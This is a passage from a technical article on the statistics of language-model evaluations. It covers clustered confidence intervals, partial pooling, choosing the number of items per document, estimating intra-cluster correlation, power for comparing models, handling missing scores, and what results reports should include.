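More recent work fits the whole hierarchy at once. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK's AI Security Institute to do this, aimed especially at tests with fewer than 20 data points each. The ICML workshop paper that found hierarchical models more stable than resampling whole clusters used the same package. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses partial pooling in tests that stop collecting answers to an item once its result is clear. The number of answers then varies widely between items, and separate averages are least reliable in that situation.

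Partial pooling does worst on unusual documents. If document 10 is garbled and the model's true accuracy on it is 45%, moving the estimate from 50% to 58% makes the estimate worse. Fogliato and colleagues warn that their intervals have the right coverage only on average over all topics, whereas ordinary intervals are meant to have it on each topic. A tester who wants to know whether the model is safe to use on one suspicious document should ask more questions about that document and rely on its score without pooling.

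## Planning the test and reporting the result

A tester largely determines the width of a clustered interval before running the test, by choosing how many documents to use and how many items to take from each. Anglin gives the example of a researcher who can label 400 texts to test a classifier that is right 90% of the time, with an intra-cluster correlation ρ of 0.1. With 10 texts from each of 40 people, the 95% interval has a half-width of 4.3 points. With 50 texts from each of eight people, the half-width is 9.3 points. The larger clusters raise the standard error by about three quarters, and having only eight people raises the t multiplier from 2.02 to 2.36. If each text came from a different person, the half-width would be about 3 points.

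Qiu tested predictions of this kind on real model answers, first estimating the variances from a pilot on 15 source questions from GSM-Symbolic, the maths test built from templates. Qiu used these variances to predict the standard deviation of a 100-problem score for four ways of choosing the problems, then measured the standard deviation on other questions.

| Templates × problems per template | Predicted standard deviation | Measured |
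|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 20 × 5 | 6.4 points | 6.5 points |
| 10 × 10 | 9.1 points | 9.1 points |

A tester who wanted a standard deviation of at most 4 points could therefore have chosen 50 templates in advance. The figures are medians over 20 random splits of the data. In individual splits, the predicted increase over the 100-template test was off by up to 16%. The predictions also corrected for the limited number of templates, which is negligible when the source of documents is large.

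### The best number of items per document

More documents are always better if they cost nothing, but usually someone has to find, license, clean or transcribe them. Let C be the cost of adding a document and c the cost of each item. With m documents and B items from each, the total cost is m(C + Bc), and the variance of the score is σ²/m × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/B]. Multiplying the two removes m, so the best B is the same for any budget:

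variance × cost = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/B] × (C + Bc)

Expanding the product leaves two terms that depend on B. One, ρcB, grows with B, and the other, (1 − ρ)C/B, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

B = √( (C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

Suppose a contract costs $100 to obtain and prepare, and a question costs $2 to write and run. The cost ratio is 50, so if ρ is 0.1, the best number is √(50 × 9), or about 21 questions per contract. The next table shows what $6,000 would buy if the model's accuracy is 90%.

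| Questions per contract | Contracts | Questions | Standard error | Margin with t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 58 | 3.9 points | ±7.9 points |
| 5 | 54 | 270 | 2.2 points | ±4.3 points |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 1.8 points | ±3.7 points |
| 21 | 42 | 882 | 1.7 points | ±3.5 points |
| 50 | 30 | 1,500 | 1.9 points | ±3.8 points |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 2.2 points | ±4.6 points |
| 200 | 12 | 2,400 | 2.8 points | ±6.2 points |

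Using 10 to 50 questions per contract works almost equally well, so a rough guess at ρ is enough to choose B. If the true value were 0.1, a tester who guessed 0.03 would use 40 questions per contract and one who guessed 0.3 would use 11, and either way the standard error would be less than 5% above the minimum. Within that range, using more documents with fewer items in each is safer because it also gives a better estimate of how much accuracy differs between documents.

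The cost ratio can be much lower when a program writes the items. In TimeStampEval, a program draws the passages at almost no cost, but the model has to process a whole transcript for each passage. If adding a transcript cost as much as running ten passages, and ρ were 0.05, the optimum would be about 14 passages per transcript. The budget for 180 passages from each of ten transcripts would then cover 14 passages from each of 79 transcripts, and the effective sample size would rise from 181 to about 670.

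To reach a given margin h, the tester solves for the number of documents:

m = t² × p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/B] / h²

For a margin of 3 points in the contract example, this gives 58 contracts with 21 questions each. Because t depends on m, the tester starts with t = 1.96 and repeats the calculation once or twice.

### Getting ρ from a pilot

The value of ρ has little effect on the choice of B but a large effect on the width of the final confidence interval. If ρ were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the 42 contracts would give a standard error of 2.7 points, about 50% larger than planned.

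To estimate ρ, a pilot needs several items from each of several documents, analyzed with the same analysis of variance as the invented data set. With 20 items per document and an estimate of 0.1, the 95% interval for ρ is about 0.02 to 0.33 for ten documents and about 0.05 to 0.20 for thirty. Adding items from the same ten documents would narrow the interval only slightly.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they plan trials that assign whole clinics or schools to a treatment. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* reports that pilots for such trials have only eight clusters on average. Qiu cites simulations by Eldridge and colleagues (2016) in which pilots were usually too small to estimate ρ precisely enough to plan the main trial. For language model tests, Qiu recommends at least 15 sources. With six sources, the predicted increase in the standard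 deviation ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high.

Earlier results on the same test are often a better basis for estimating ρ than a new pilot, and they require no new model calls. Qiu's GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560 model calls, while one evaluation took 1,600, so a pilot is worth running only if the tester will use the estimate many times. Published values of ρ would also help, but Anglin notes that psychologists have no catalogue of typical values for text classification like the one education researchers have for school test scores.

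When no estimate of ρ is available, the tester can plan with a pessimistic value, such as 0.2 for questions about documents. The tester can also run the test in two stages, estimating ρ from the first batch of documents and using that estimate to decide how many more to add. That decision should depend on the estimate of ρ and not on whether the score looks good so far.

### How many documents a comparison needs

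The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to compare two models:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' average scores. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' answer variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per question. For the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so the first factor is 7.85.

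In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9, the answers don't vary, and the tester wants to detect a difference of 3 points. The formula gives 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. Extra runs help when answers vary a lot. With 198 questions and an answer variance of 1/6 for each model, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

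For clustered questions, Miller replaces each variance with a version that includes the products of pairs from the same cluster. With equal-sized documents, this multiplies n, the number of questions needed, by the design effect of the score differences. To detect a true lead of four points, the second model's lead in the invented comparison, the formula for independent questions gives 581 questions, or 29 documents with 20 each. The clustered version gives 57 documents. A tester who planned for 29 would have about an even chance of detecting the lead. With the original ten documents, the lead would have to be about 11 points for 80% power.

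Miller writes that the clustered variances can go into the formula without further changes. This works only if the new test has the same number of items per document as the data used to estimate the variances. With 100 questions per document instead of 20, the comparison would need about 35 documents and 3,500 questions. The formula would give fewer than 1,200 questions if it reused the clustered variances from the test with 20 questions per document.

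The unit of analysis can substantially change the p-value when comparing models. *DiagnosticIQ*, the test of advice on industrial maintenance, compared its top two models on 5,180 questions based on 116 rules. The p-value was 0.15 with questions treated as independent and 0.51 with rules as the unit. At the rule level, no two of the four closest leading models differed significantly.

### Items without a score

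Some items have no score because the model times out, the grading program can't read the answer, or a human rater skips it. Dropping these items biases the result if hard items are more likely to be missing. Suppose eight of the ten wrong answers on document 10 of the invented data set were time-outs. Dropping them would raise the score from 82% to 85.4% (164 out of 192).

A time-out is a failure from the user's point of view, so it should usually count as wrong. Missing human ratings are harder, because the model may have answered well. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, use an estimator that handles them in three steps:

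1. Predict every item's score from its recorded features, such as its text and language.
2. Estimate each item's probability of having a score. Where there is a score, divide the prediction error by this probability and add the result to the prediction.
3. Average these corrected values, and apply the clustered formula to them for the standard error.

The estimator is called doubly robust because its average is right in large samples if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. Zeng and colleagues tested it on 81,937 messages from 9,808 conversations after deliberately removing some of the human ratings. Intervals based only on the remaining ratings missed the true averages. The corrected estimates were closer, but for humour the interval contained the true average only when it was clustered by conversation.

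The method assumes that the recorded features explain which scores are missing. The proof also requires that there be many clusters and that the square of the largest cluster's size be small compared with the total number of items. For ten transcripts of 180 passages each, that square is 18 times the total. With so few documents, it is simpler to compute the score twice, first counting all the missing items as wrong and then counting them all as right. In the example, that gives 82% and 86%.

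### What to report

A reader needs enough information to tell what the interval covers and to recompute it. The table shows two reports on the invented data set; the sampling details are also invented.

| | Poor report | Good report |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 82% (95% interval 76.7% to 87.3%) | 82% (95% interval 67.9% to 90.7%) |
| Target quantity | "Accuracy on document questions" | Mean accuracy over all documents in the archive, with the published prompt |
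| Items and documents | n = 200 | 200 questions, 20 on each of 10 documents |
| Choice of documents | Not stated | Random draw from a list of 4,000 |
| Cluster level | Not stated | Document, with ρ estimated at 0.13 |
| Interval method | Not stated | Adjusted Wilson, clustered standard error of 5.1 points, 9 degrees of freedom |
| Accuracy by document | Not stated | 100, 95, 95, 90, 90, 85, 80, 75, 60 and 50% |
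| Runs | Not stated | One per question |

The accuracies by document are the most useful line in the report. With these and the item counts, a reader can calculate a clustered interval, a forecast for a new document, or a mean with different weights. A file of item scores with document labels is even better, because it also allows paired comparisons with other models.

A report should state the number of clusters as well as the cluster level. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of how prompt wording affects language models that grade answers, resampled whole source records to check its intervals. In an earlier version, the script inferred the records from the items' names and counted 250 records for one task, although its 250 items came from only 125. The intervals labelled as clustered by source were therefore clustered by item for that task and one other. The corrected intervals didn't change the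 conclusions, but readers couldn't have spotted the error from the word "clustered" alone.

How the tester drew the sample can matter just as much. Noonan notes that the paper on the PASC method doesn't state whether its calibration examples were single sentences or whole documents. In Noonan's own samples of whole documents, about 1,000 sentences gave only as much information as a few hundred independent ones.

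Existing standards cover parts of this list. Miller suggests reporting the cluster count and printing the standard error in parentheses. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI developers report chemical and biological safety tests, requires a measure of uncertainty, a confidence level for any interval, and, for full credit, the number of runs. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from government AI institutes, recommends reporting the purpose of the test, the methods, the model's configuration, the uncertainty and possible sources of error. Requiring an interval isn't enough, since the poor report above has one.

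### How often papers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced language model benchmarks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so at most 16.0% used clustered intervals for those comparisons. 17.1% chose any of their items at random.

Smaller reviews from 2026 found that only some studies reported uncertainty. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) audited a narrow research area and found that 12 of 27 papers gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 sets of results on fairness in hiring had no measure of variability. Anglin informally searched psychology articles that used language models and found that fewer than half reported any uncertainty.

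Nobody seems to have counted how often papers or system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, give clustered intervals. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gave confidence intervals for many tests, but its formula treated questions as independent. Miller therefore thinks the intervals for reading comprehension tests are probably too narrow.

### Checking a published result

A reader who has only an accuracy p and a number of items n can still estimate how wide the interval should be:

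1. Find the number of documents, m. If the paper doesn't give it, the data set's own documentation or the document names in the published files may.
2. Divide n by m to get the items per document, B. If a few documents supply most of the items, use the size-weighted average.
3. Choose a range for ρ. For questions about documents, 0.01 to 0.3 is a reasonable start, and reading tests such as DROP may be higher still. For variants of one template, 0.3 to 0.9 is safer.
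4. Compute the effective sample size, n / [1 + ρ(B − 1)], for several values in the range.
5. Compute an interval from each, using the number of documents for the degrees of freedom.
6. Find the value of ρ at which the paper's conclusion would fail, and judge whether the true ρ could be that high.

Suppose a paper reports 88% accuracy on 3,000 questions and concludes that the model exceeds a required 85%. The binomial interval is 86.8% to 89.2%. The data set's documentation shows that 50 questions came from each of 60 contracts.

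| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size | Adjusted Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,013 | 86.5% to 89.4% |
| 0.05 | 870 | 85.6% to 90.0% |
| 0.10 | 508 | 84.8% to 90.6% |
| 0.30 | 191 | 82.5% to 91.9% |

The conclusion holds if ρ is below about 0.09, which is quite possible but far from certain, so the reader should ask for the accuracy on each contract. If the number of contracts were unknown, the published interval would support a claim about further questions on the same contracts, but not about questions on new contracts.

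The same caution applies to rankings. Chandrahas re-tested nine models' MMLU scores from the Llama 3 report using only their accuracies and the number of questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. Chandrahas calls three an upper bound, because a paired test on the item scores would detect smaller gaps. But the re-test treats questions as independent and can't recover correlation between them. If the ranking is meant to hold for other subjects, more than three gaps could be uncertain.

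Readers can also estimate the effective sample size from a published clustered interval. *DiagnosticIQ* gives its best model 75.9% when each rule counts equally, with a rule-level interval of 72.0% to 79.7%. That implies a standard error of 1.9 points and an effective sample size of about 485. However, the paper reports a ρ of 0.90 and an effective sample size of about 130, which would require a margin of more than 7 points instead of 3.9. The 0.90 may measure the reliability of a rule's average score rather than the correlation between single questions. A lower ρ would also fit the finding that only 7.3% of rule-model pairs had all answers right or all wrong.
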